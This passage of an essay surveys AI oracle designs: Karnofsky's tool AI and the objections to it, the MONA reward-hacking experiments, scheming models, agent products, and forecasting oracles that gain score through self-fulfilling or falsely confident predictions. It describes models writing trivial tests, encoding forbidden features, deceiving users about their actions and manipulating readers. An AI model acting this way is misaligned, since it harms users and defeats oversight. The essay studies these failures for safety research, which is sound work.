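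If that assumption holds and nobody tampers with the computer, the AI will probably settle on harmless models eventually, and the probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof does not cover the period before then, for which Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the argument, states that any power the AI sought would be limited to the inside of the box. However, the operator is also inside the box, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI would try to give convincing answers, which need not be correct. They do not consider this dangerous, because people could discover a faulty answer, learn from it and try again. That seems reasonable for a faulty proof,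 but less so for a medicine or a machine that could do irreversible harm before anyone found the fault.

They are more concerned that the AI might demand a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside. They reply that it could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This would work, but the operator could not then use any answer from that session.

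Experiments with trained models support part of the case for this repair. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a programming task and then write a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. This resembles an oracle arranging to receive easy questions. The researchers then used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the model's later success. The model trained this way had a lower measured score, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

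In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then decided whether to approve them using only its summaries. It was supposed to ignore nationality, but the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, while the short-sighted training did not. But the hints returned when the researchers rewarded each summary according to the decision a fixed model made from it. An oracle's designers could make the same mistake by rewarding each answer according to what people later do with it.

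Farquhar and colleagues note that their method does not prevent failures that take only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It can also reduce performance, because a system trained this way may never learn an excellent plan whose value people cannot see in advance. The method removes the reward for long-term scheming but does not guarantee that the trained model has no long-term aims. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers how a model might acquire goals that extend beyond the period over which training rewards it. If such a model understood that it was in training, it might seek high rewards in each session as a way to gain power later, and its designers would see an oracle doing its best on every question, as they had intended.

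## An oracle that recommends plans for people to carry out

An oracle with the goal of answering correctly has reasons to take over computers and to change its users. The planning oracle is an attempt to avoid such a goal. It searches for the best plan and leaves people to carry it out.

The proposal appeared in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an email exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. A driver enters a destination, and the program compares possible routes and displays the best one. Google Maps is far better than Karnofsky at planning routes, but it doesn't drive his car. The driver can rule out a road and ask again, or ignore the advice.

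Karnofsky repeated the proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reprints this part of it. Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action. A tool explains it to the user, along with its likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can leave out the acting. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software allowed this, and he expected very capable AI to allow it too. He did not regard his tool as a boxed oracle, because it would have no aim to pursue if someone let it out.

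### The program, line by line

Karnofsky wrote the design out in pseudocode, a sketch of a program for people to read. It has six steps:

1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the user's request into a rule that gives each outcome a score.
2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` starts a loop that takes each action on a fixed list in turn.
3. `prediction_function($action,$data)` forecasts the outcome of that action from a fixed body of data.
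4. `utility_function($action_outcome)` scores the forecast.
5. `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` compares the score with the best one so far. If the new score is higher, the program stores it together with the action.
6. `report($leading_action)` displays the winner much as Google Maps displays a route, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Suppose a hospital asks how to avoid running out of beds in January. The program predicts that the hospital would run short on nine days if it hired temporary nurses, on six if it opened another ward, and on four if it postponed some operations. Plans with fewer such days score higher, so the program reports the plan to postpone operations.

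This program has no code for sending email, buying computers or changing itself. It also keeps no running total of correct answers, so it would gain nothing from easier questions. If more data would help, it can recommend that people collect some.

Karnofsky believed that only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of people and computers at the time. He pictured it predicting the way humans do, but on faster hardware. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn chose that one, saying it hid all the potential problems. Tallinn wanted designers to consider what the system would do with a very hard question, such as whether a certain program ever halts, and to explain what would keep the calculation from having harmful side effects.

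Karnofsky expected his tool to be enormously dangerous, because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted, including superweapons and control of the world. But he thought this danger came from the user and that research on giving AI good goals would do little to reduce it.

### Four parts that the program leaves blank

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky calls four parts of the program "magical", meaning only that nobody has explained how they work. These parts are understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, searching for a plan and explaining the result.

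Getting an AI to understand its user now looks easier than it did in 2012. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) points out that ChatGPT already interprets most requests with common sense, and predicts that a robot controlled by a similar model could fill a cauldron on request without flooding the room. This weakens the objection for ordinary requests. But a planning oracle searches a very large number of plans for the one that scores highest. If the score differs even slightly from what the user meant, the search may find a plan that exploits the difference.

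Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more exact by suggesting that AIXI, Hutter's mathematically defined agent, compute a policy. A fixed routine would print the policy, another would answer questions about its effects, and people would keep adjusting the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own input. Designers can give it a goal about what its camera records, but nobody knows how to give it a goal about how many patients recover. He acknowledged that other planning oracles need not share this fault. Still, the program's fourth line scores outcomes, so its model of the world must represent patients in a form that the scoring rule can use.

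The search cannot work as written because there are too many possible actions. A plan with ten steps and a hundred options at each step has 10²⁰ versions. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need more than three thousand years to score them all. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a solution, but finding the shortest solution is very hard. Researchers took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. A planning oracle that was better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

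The program looks harmless partly because its loop is simple, but a search that conducts research also has to decide what to investigate and how much computing power to use. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom suggests that such software might plan how to look for a solution, and that the plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Karnofsky's code contains no step that would carry out such a plan, but nobody has shown that a search capable of original research could be as passive as his loop.

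### Why the report is also a choice

Karnofsky wanted a fixed routine to print the plan, so that nothing would choose the wording for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky answered that any plan has too many consequences to list, so something has to select the ones worth mentioning. Suppose a plan would free a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. If the system has no information that people value music, it may leave the overwriting out of its report, but a report of every change to every file would be too long for anyone to finish.

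Google Maps can use a fixed display because its designers knew in advance what drivers care about, such as distance, time and tolls. The designers of a general-purpose planner have no such short list, so a fixed routine for explaining its plans would avoid manipulation but sometimes omit what matters most. To reduce the omissions, designers might let the system choose the explanation that gives the user the best understanding. The system would then be acting as an agent, because it would have to predict how each possible explanation would change the user's mind and choose its text to bring about that change.

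### A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an example he simplified from one by a reader called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system chooses its answer by a score, and the failure depends on what the score rewards.

| What the score rewards | An answer that could win | What happens |
|---|---|---|
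| Accuracy of the patient's beliefs | "You will die soon, and nothing can prevent it." | The patient believes this and commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. |
| Goodness of the outcome | "This operation carries no risk." | The patient agrees to an operation that they would have refused if they had known the risk. |
| Happiness of the patient | "Take this drug every day." | The drug makes the patient happy, and the disease gets worse. |

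The answer in the first row is accurate only because the patient read it. Under the second criterion, the system can give a false answer whenever doing so leads to an outcome that it rates as good. The patient then loses the chance to refuse, even if the rating is correct. If the rating is wrong, for example because it gives no weight to a side effect that the patient would hate, the patient also loses the chance to notice the mistake. Rewarding happiness favours anything that produces the feeling, whether or not it helps the patient.

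An obvious repair, requiring both an accurate belief and a good outcome, would rule out the self-fulfilling prognosis, because it leads to a death, and the reassurance about the operation, because it is false. It would not rule out true statements selected to push the patient toward one choice. It also requires a definition of a good outcome, which is the kind of specification the tool was supposed to avoid.

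None of these failures follows from Karnofsky's code as written, because it scores actions and reports the one with the highest score, but does not score the possible reports. They arise when a designer adds a requirement that the user understand the plan. Yudkowsky expects designers to do this after the first dozen answers that people would have to take on faith. The example is therefore an objection to a likely fix, and Karnofsky could instead keep his fixed routine and accept less helpful explanations.

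### Plans judged by their summaries

*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) imagines someone asking such a tool to prevent human suffering. In the hopeful version, it lists two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases, and people choose the cure. Armstrong expects a much longer list, with many ways to kill everyone, then many ways to lobotomise everyone, and possibly no good plan at all. He thinks even this list would be useful, because it would show people that the tool had misunderstood them, and they could correct it and try again.

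But this works only if people can recognise a bad plan. A real plan would be a series of instructions to run a certain algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and send a certain email to a politician, with no line that reads "kill all humans". People would have to judge it by the tool's summary, so the tool needs a standard for good summaries. Suppose the standard is that people in the future would agree that the summary was good. Depending on how the designers define agreement, the top-ranked plan might be to kill everyone and describe this as curing everyone, since nobody would be left to disagree. Another plan that meets the standard would turn the tool into an agent that alters people's minds until they approve of the summary.

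People could not solve this by comparing several summaries and picking the best, because they wouldn't know what the summaries described. They could train the tool on small problems where they knew the answer, but Armstrong doubts that good summaries of small problems would guarantee good summaries of plans that affect the whole future. He thinks spot checks would be better than nothing but not much of a safeguard.

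Armstrong finds one kind of plan that a human in the loop would stop. An agent might carry out to the end a plan that began with killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, but people following it would become suspicious after the first or second death and give up. A tool that predicted this would give the plan a low score. For the same reason, it would give higher scores to plans that people would not want to stop until it was too late.

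A commenter on the 2012 critique noticed that Karnofsky's third line is ambiguous, and whether the tool makes that prediction depends on how the line is read. The prediction function could forecast what would happen if people carried out the action, or what would happen if the program displayed it. Suppose plan A would free 90 hospital beds if staff completed it, but they would find it so distressing that 80 per cent of the time they would abandon it and free none. Plan B would free 60 beds, and nobody would object to it.

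| What the program predicts | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Beds freed if staff carry out the plan | **90** | 60 |
| Beds freed if the program displays the plan | 18 | **60** |

A program that predicts the effect of displaying the plan gives more practical advice here, but it could raise plan A's score from 18 toward 90 by describing the plan in a way that hid the distressing part. If the program instead assumes that staff will carry out the plan, hiding something doesn't raise the score. It will sometimes recommend plans that people refuse to follow, but they can see why they are refusing. Armstrong's objection is therefore much stronger against the version that predicts the effect of displaying the plan, and Karnofsky's code doesn't specify which version he meant.

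### When people can check a plan

Karnofsky's main defence is that people do not have to accept the first answer. They can ask for the reasons, look at the alternatives, change the request and run the program again. He compares this with software development, where programmers examine a program's output through a display they can understand and correct the program before they rely on it. People can check a route on Google Maps, for example, even though they can't follow the calculations that produced it. He thought this approach would be faster and safer than proving in advance that a design was safe.

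Checking works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a reader can check each step of a mathematical proof without trusting whoever wrote it. If a planning oracle gives a proof with a false step, a competent reader can reject it, however persuasive the oracle is. Checking a proof can confirm its claim, but it doesn't show that the theorem was worth proving or that people will use it well.

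Yudkowsky gives examples of answers that people could not check. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, might recommend a pawn move based on a tree of billions of possible continuations, with a score at the end of each branch. Similarly, an oracle might offer a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm by reasoning that the protein would fold as predicted. Chemists could make and test the protein, which is a real safeguard, but the test would show only the effects they measured. A plan that changes a country's power grid or releases a new organism might not allow a second attempt if the first went wrong.

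A plan can also be too long to check properly, even when every step is simple. If a plan has 2,000 steps and a person spends five minutes on each, checking it takes more than four working weeks. The danger may lie in a combination of steps that different people carry out, none of whom sees anything wrong. Gwern adds that users check less as they come to trust a tool. Being able to check a plan gives no protection if people have stopped checking, though experiments are needed to find out how much people defer to AI advice.

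Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how often designers can make a complicated system understandable. Yudkowsky mentioned the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, but Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of seeing the reasons for its recommendations. In his own plans for AI, Yudkowsky wanted to keep some parts understandable to programmers. He expected this to cause perhaps 30 per cent of the total difficulty and thought the plans might fail on that point. So he agreed that inspection was valuable but expected it to be harder than it is with Google Maps.

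### The pressure to remove the human

Tallinn pointed out that a programmer could turn even a safe planning oracle into an agent with a simple loop that queries the oracle for the best action, carries it out and repeats. In his example, the loop repeatedly queries the oracle for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably work, but doubted that a sensible person would want to run one. He expected people to connect software to the world only when they were very confident that it was safe.

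The oracle might recommend that people turn it into an agent. Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that the AI is the most effective resource its owner has for almost any goal, so the best plan will often be to turn it into an agent with that goal, or to consult it so often that the result is much the same. One commenter replied that instructing the AI to do a limited task and stop would prevent this. Armstrong answered that the AI could stop after suggesting a single plan, and that plan could still be one that makes it an agent. People could refuse the plan if they recognised it, which again depends on the summary.

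Gwern argues that people will want to make the change anyway. Part of his argument is economic and uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a process can get when only one part of it speeds up. Suppose an AI and a human supervisor each spend five minutes on a decision. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the decision takes 5.05 minutes instead of ten, and the supervisor accounts for 99 per cent of that time. Improving the AI further can never make the process more than twice as fast as it was originally. The owner would therefore gain more by removing the supervisor as the AI gets better.

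The supervisor may also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

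Gwern also argues that agents are more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose its own data, experiments and calculations. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves of human players, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so given enough data it should never do worse than a tool.

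This part of the argument proves less than the economic part. Many of his examples are choices within a computation, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to think. A text-only oracle can make those choices too, and AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer. These examples are a reason to expect capable oracles to contain a lot of search, as Yudkowsky did, but not a reason to let them act in the world. The advantage of acting in the world is clearest when the data come from the world, as with laboratory experiments or customers' reactions. YouTube, for example, replaced a system that predicted the next video a person would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the project's lead author called the change the largest single launch improvement in two years and said that the new system could lead users "toward a different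 state".

Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) accepts that people will have an incentive to build agents but argues that this is a reason to stop at oracles. However good safe AI becomes, someone will be able to build a more powerful and less safe version, so countries and companies will eventually have to agree on a limit. Byrnes thinks a limit at oracles would be easier to enforce than one that allowed some agents. Auditors might be able to verify compliance with a rule that the most capable systems may only put pixels on a screen, while a rule about how cautious an agent must be would be vague. It would also be easier for a rogue employee to remove an agent's restraints than to turn an oracle into an agent. In the meantime, people could use oracles to design better oracles or to work out how to build a safe agent.

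Byrnes assumes throughout that someone has already built an oracle that gives honest answers and doesn't manipulate people. Commenters also doubted that the limit would hold. One expected any company close to the limit to insist that its next upgrade was still permitted. In 2022 Byrnes added a note at the top of the post saying it "has some errors, and is certainly not reflective of my current thinking". He did not list the errors there or refute any particular argument. His point about a clear rule still seems sound to me as a matter of enforcement, but the technical barrier has turned out to be low, because developers now make agents by connecting a language model to a program that carries out its requests.

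Later events support Gwern's view of what companies would sell, though it was still possible to doubt him in April 2023. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant thought Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had both been fairly wrong, because the new language models were far more general than Karnofsky's side had expected but "extremely non-agentic". Another replied that development was clearly heading toward agents, and promised to admit being very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete five years later.

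That took less than four years to settle. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, already quoted several companies' announcements about agents and attributed them to demand from users and investors. In September 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse* advertised a personal agent that "doesn't just answer questions, it actually does the work". Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, reported that Muse could open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. OpenAI launched a competitor called Dots the same month. By December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* was offering them to ordinary subscribers worldwide as assistants that find ways to help before anyone asks. A planning oracle produces a plan only when someone asks a question, so these products have removed the human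 from the start of the process as well as from many of the later steps.

They still require some human approval. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that users still had to approve purchases. Muse also needs authorisation before it carries out a plan, and *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) described a separate agent, Sentinel, that helps stop Muse from doing things the user has not approved. Another AI therefore now does some of the checking that Karnofsky assigned to people.

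Karnofsky's expectation that people would wait until they were very confident of safety has held up less well. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), OpenAI launched Dots amid a series of disclosures about its agents misbehaving in tests. The day before, the company had announced that it was scrapping a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots ran on an earlier model that OpenAI considered much better aligned. In Karnofsky's terms, the scrapped model had a faulty `report` step, and it could also act. In one of OpenAI's examples for Dots, an assistant notices a price cut on a television its user recently bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Unless the user looks up the price and the policy separately, they are relying on the assistant's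 summary when they approve the request.

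## An oracle scored on whether its predictions come true

Unlike a planning oracle, which tells people what they could do, a forecasting oracle only gives probabilities, such as a 30 per cent chance that a hospital will run out of beds in January. Its developers score each forecast once they know what happened. Researchers already train language models this way. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several strictly proper scoring rules as rewards for models that forecast events. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the most common measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared error.

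Under a proper scoring rule, honesty pays as long as the forecast has no effect on the outcome. The central argument against a forecasting oracle is that its forecasts often will have an effect, and that it can use this to improve its score. The argument has four premises:

1. People read the forecast before they know the outcome.
2. Their reaction changes the probability of the outcome in a predictable way.
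3. The oracle can predict that reaction.
4. The oracle announces the forecast with the best expected score, taking the reaction into account.

If all four are true, the oracle will sometimes cause the event it predicts and sometimes announce a probability that differs from its own estimate. This can happen even if it has no goal of gaining power or freedom. Limiting its goal to the current question doesn't prevent this, because the influence and the reward both come from its answer to that question.

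### The reaction function

The reaction function *f* gives the probability of an event once people have read a forecast of *p*. For tomorrow's rain, *f*(*p*) is the same whatever the forecast. For a run on a bank, it may rise with *p*, because depositors who read that a run is likely will rush to withdraw their money. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of machine-learning research on this subject, uses the term "performative prediction" for predictions that can change reality.

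A forecast is self-consistent if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which means it is still correct after people read it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of *f*.

Suppose that developers score the oracle by squared error and it announces *p*. The expected penalty has the same two parts as it did for the rain forecast, but the true probability is now *f*(*p*) instead of a fixed number *q*:

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

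The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises uncertainty. The second is largest when the event has a 50 per cent chance of happening and falls to zero as that chance approaches 0 or 100 per cent. An oracle that forecasts rain can reduce only the first term, but one that forecasts a bank run can also reduce the second, because its forecast can make the outcome more certain.

### A bank with two correct forecasts

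Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecasts about a bank. If the oracle announces a 5 per cent chance of a run, most depositors leave their money where it is, and the chance of a run is 5 per cent. If it announces 98 per cent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 98 per cent. Both forecasts are self-consistent, so the first term is zero for each. The second term is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5 per cent forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the 98 per cent forecast. Given these two options, the oracle announces 98 per cent because the total is lower, and the announcement makes a run very likely.

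The oracle picks whichever outcome it can make more certain, whether or not it is a disaster, and its score doesn't depend on how many people lose their savings. If the calm forecast had been 1 per cent, its expected penalty would have been 0.0099, and the oracle would have kept the bank open.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton introduces the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy with the story of a bank run. In 1932, a false rumour spreads that the flourishing Last National Bank is insolvent, and enough depositors believe it that the bank fails. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. He adds that the prophet will cite what happened as proof of having been right from the beginning.

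An oracle's developers could make the same mistake. If they checked a hundred forecasts of a 98 per cent chance of a bank run and found that about 98 of the banks had suffered one, they would correctly conclude that the oracle was well calibrated. But they might not realise that most of those banks would have survived without the forecasts.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) defines the term more strictly than Merton did. The belief must cause the behaviour that makes it come true, a different belief would have to have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened. By this test, a forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is self-consistent but not self-fulfilling, because the sun would rise whatever anyone believed. Biggs points out that real cases are hard to identify, since banks also fail because they are insolvent. Economic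 historians therefore suspect a self-fulfilling panic only when a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks cannot explain its failure. Experiments give stronger evidence. An oracle's developers could not tell from its accuracy alone whether its forecasts had caused bank runs or only predicted them, but they could withhold some forecasts at random and compare the outcomes.

### Whether a correct public forecast exists

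Some forecasts prevent what they predict. Merton called these suicidal prophecies and left them aside. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. If the forecast is 90 per cent, the government acts and there are few infections. If it is 10 per cent, the government does nothing and there are many. No forecast is correct once the government has read it.

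Such cases led some people to think that social scientists could never make correct public predictions. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued against this view, as did Herbert Simon in an article on election polls the same year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both arguments use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. They show that a correct public prediction exists if the predicted quantity has upper and lower limits and responds continuously to the forecast.

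For a single probability, the proof is short. The true probability cannot be lower than the forecast when the oracle announces 0, or higher than the forecast when it announces 1. So if *f* has no jumps, the true probability must equal the forecast at some point from 0 to 1. The pandemic example has no such point because the government's policy changes suddenly at one half.

The theorem does not show how to find the correct forecast. Palacio-Vera notes that finding it requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how much people believe the forecaster, and that forecasters may never know this. In more complicated settings, a correct forecast may not exist. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

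Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. A forecast of heavy traffic makes heavy traffic less likely, so *f* slopes downward and, if it is continuous, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and because a forecast of a run makes one more likely, *f* slopes upward and there may be several self-consistent forecasts. For Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, the existence of even one was a welcome result. An oracle's designers also have to ask which one, if any, the oracle would choose.

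### When the best-scoring forecast is false

Suppose an oracle announces the probability *p* that a town will run out of petrol, and drivers fill their tanks when they expect a shortage. The reaction function *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p* gives the chance of a shortage after the announcement, which is 20 per cent if the oracle announces 0 per cent and 80 per cent if it announces 100 per cent. The only self-consistent forecast is 50 per cent, the solution to *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The table shows the expected penalty.

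| Forecast | True chance after people read it | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | **0.20** |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | **0.20** |

The only honest forecast has the worst score. The oracle can score better by announcing that a shortage is certain, although it knows that the true chance will then be 80 per cent. Announcing that a shortage is impossible would score equally well, so some tiny difference in the oracle's calculations would determine whether there is a panic or a calm week.

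LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls a prophecy self-fulfilling if making it makes it more likely to come true, which is a looser definition than Merton's. The forecast that a shortage is certain fits this definition because it raises the chance of a shortage from 50 to 80 per cent, but the forecast is still false. Readers could rely on the number in the bank example, but here a town council that planned on a shortage being certain would be wrong one time in five.

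A weaker reaction can produce the same effect. If *f*(*p*) = 0.49 + 0.3*p*, the self-consistent forecast is 70 per cent, with an expected penalty of 0.21. The best-scoring forecast is 85 per cent, which makes the true chance 74.5 per cent and reduces the expected penalty to 0.201. The improvement is small, but an oracle that maximises its score will still give the 85 per cent forecast.

### How general the problem is

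These examples use squared error and convenient numbers, but Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem does not depend on either. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function for which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast, yet some other forecast scores better. The reaction in their proof is always smaller than the change in the forecast, so the problem can arise even if people don't overreact. They also showed that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, there is zero probability that the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also self-consistent.

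A small change to a forecast shows why honesty is rarely optimal. If the forecast in the second petrol example moves from 70 to 71 per cent, the true chance rises to 70.3 per cent, so the forecast is now wrong by 0.7 percentage points. Because the gap is squared, this error adds only about 0.00005 to the penalty. But the move toward certainty reduces the penalty by about 0.0012, more than twenty times as much. The oracle keeps exaggerating until the two effects balance.

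Their work also gives a formula for where that happens. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of an accurate forecast when the true probability is *p*. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f* ′(*p*) × *G*′(*p*) / *G*″(*p*),

where *f* ′ is the slope of the reaction function, *G*′ is the slope of *G*, and *G*″ is its curvature. The slope *G*′ measures how much the oracle gains by making the event more likely, and *G*″ measures how strongly the rule punishes a misreport. For squared error, the fraction is simply *p* − ½. The forecast of 85 per cent is therefore wrong by 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is the gap between 85 and 74.5 per cent.

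Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear reaction functions. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. A forecast would be about that far off if it overstated one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understated another's by 7. The result shows that sizeable errors are common in the model, but because the reactions were random, it is not an estimate of how real readers would respond.

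They also give the example of a bank run whose probability is *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9) when the oracle announces a forecast of *p*. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are self-consistent. Under squared error, 10 and 90 per cent tie for the lowest expected penalty of the three, at 0.09. But announcing that a run is certain makes it 94.6 per cent likely, for an expected penalty of only 0.054. An oracle that minimises its penalty would therefore choose a forecast that makes a run likely and also exaggerates its probability.

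### The pull toward a more predictable world

An oracle that answers many questions has an incentive each time to make the outcome easier to predict. Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) made this worry familiar to AI safety researchers. In the story, people discuss a machine that predicts whatever its users ask about. They consider whether a system that only tries to reduce its prediction errors might end up making self-fulfilling prophecies and making the world more predictable.

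Suppose someone asks such a machine every morning what he will do that day and usually does what it predicts. If it predicts a complicated day, he may forget part of it or change his mind, but he can easily comply with a prediction that he will eat the same breakfast and watch television. The simple predictions come true more often, and his life becomes more regular than if he had never asked.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) applies the same reasoning to forecasts of inflation, crime and health care, and mentions an extreme case in which an AI causes people's deaths because the dead are more predictable than the living. An oracle would need enormous influence to do this. An oracle that cares only about its current forecast would also try to influence fewer things, since it has no reason to make March more predictable when someone has asked about January. But it could still be very harmful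 if someone asked whether a war would start.

### Changing the scoring rule

The most obvious repair is to find a scoring rule that rewards honesty even when people react to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that this is nearly possible for questions with two outcomes. If designers know a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome, they can choose a rule under which the highest-scoring forecast is as close to the truth as they like. This requires *G*′ in the formula above to be small compared with *G*″ at every probability, which an exponential function can achieve.

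However, the rule rewards accuracy far more for some probabilities than for others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents near one half. They proved that every rule with this guarantee has the same imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as designers demand smaller errors. A model trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the rule rewards accuracy heavily. When a question has three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain level for all reactions of a given strength.

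Even a perfect rule of this kind would not solve the bank problem. If the oracle must choose between correctly forecasting a 5 per cent chance of a run and correctly forecasting a 98 per cent chance, a rule that only enforces accuracy gives it no reason to choose the forecast that makes a run less likely. The rules that Oesterheld and colleagues constructed still make it prefer one of the two forecasts, and that may be the one that makes a run more likely.

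Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the penalty for uncertainty and scoring only the gap (*p* − *f*(*p*))². This would stop rewarding the oracle for making events more certain. But developers see only whether the event happened, not its probability, so they have to estimate the gap from several events with the same forecast. If the event happens in a fraction *h* of *n* cases, the estimate is

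(*h* − *p*)² − *h*(1 − *h*)/(*n* − 1).

The second part subtracts the error due to chance. Suppose the oracle announces that a petrol shortage is certain in each of ten similar towns, and eight of them run out. The estimate is 0.04 − 0.16/9, or about 0.022. Over many such groups of ten towns, the estimate would average 0.04. An honest forecast of 50 per cent would average zero, so it would score better.

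The method needs at least two comparable events, since the formula divides by *n* − 1. This is a serious limit for an oracle, because many of the forecasts people care about most concern events that happen only once. In the bank example, forecasts of 5 and 98 per cent would now both score zero. That removes the oracle's reason to cause the run, but it may still cause one by chance.

### Forecasts for each possible response

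Another repair targets the second premise. The government can ask how likely infections are to rise with social distancing and how likely they are to rise without it, instead of asking simply whether they will rise. If the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision about distancing, it has no further effect once that decision is fixed. The oracle can then correctly predict few infections with distancing and many without. Boeken and colleagues proved that correct forecasts exist whenever the responses in the question account for all of the forecast's influence.

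The oracle can still manipulate which response people choose. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose treatment A has a 50 per cent chance of success, treatment B has a 25 per cent chance, and a doctor will choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the oracle forecasts both accurately, the doctor chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it forecasts B accurately but gives A only a 20 per cent chance, the doctor chooses B, which lowers the expected error to 0.1875. Nobody discovers the false forecast for A because the doctor doesn't use A.

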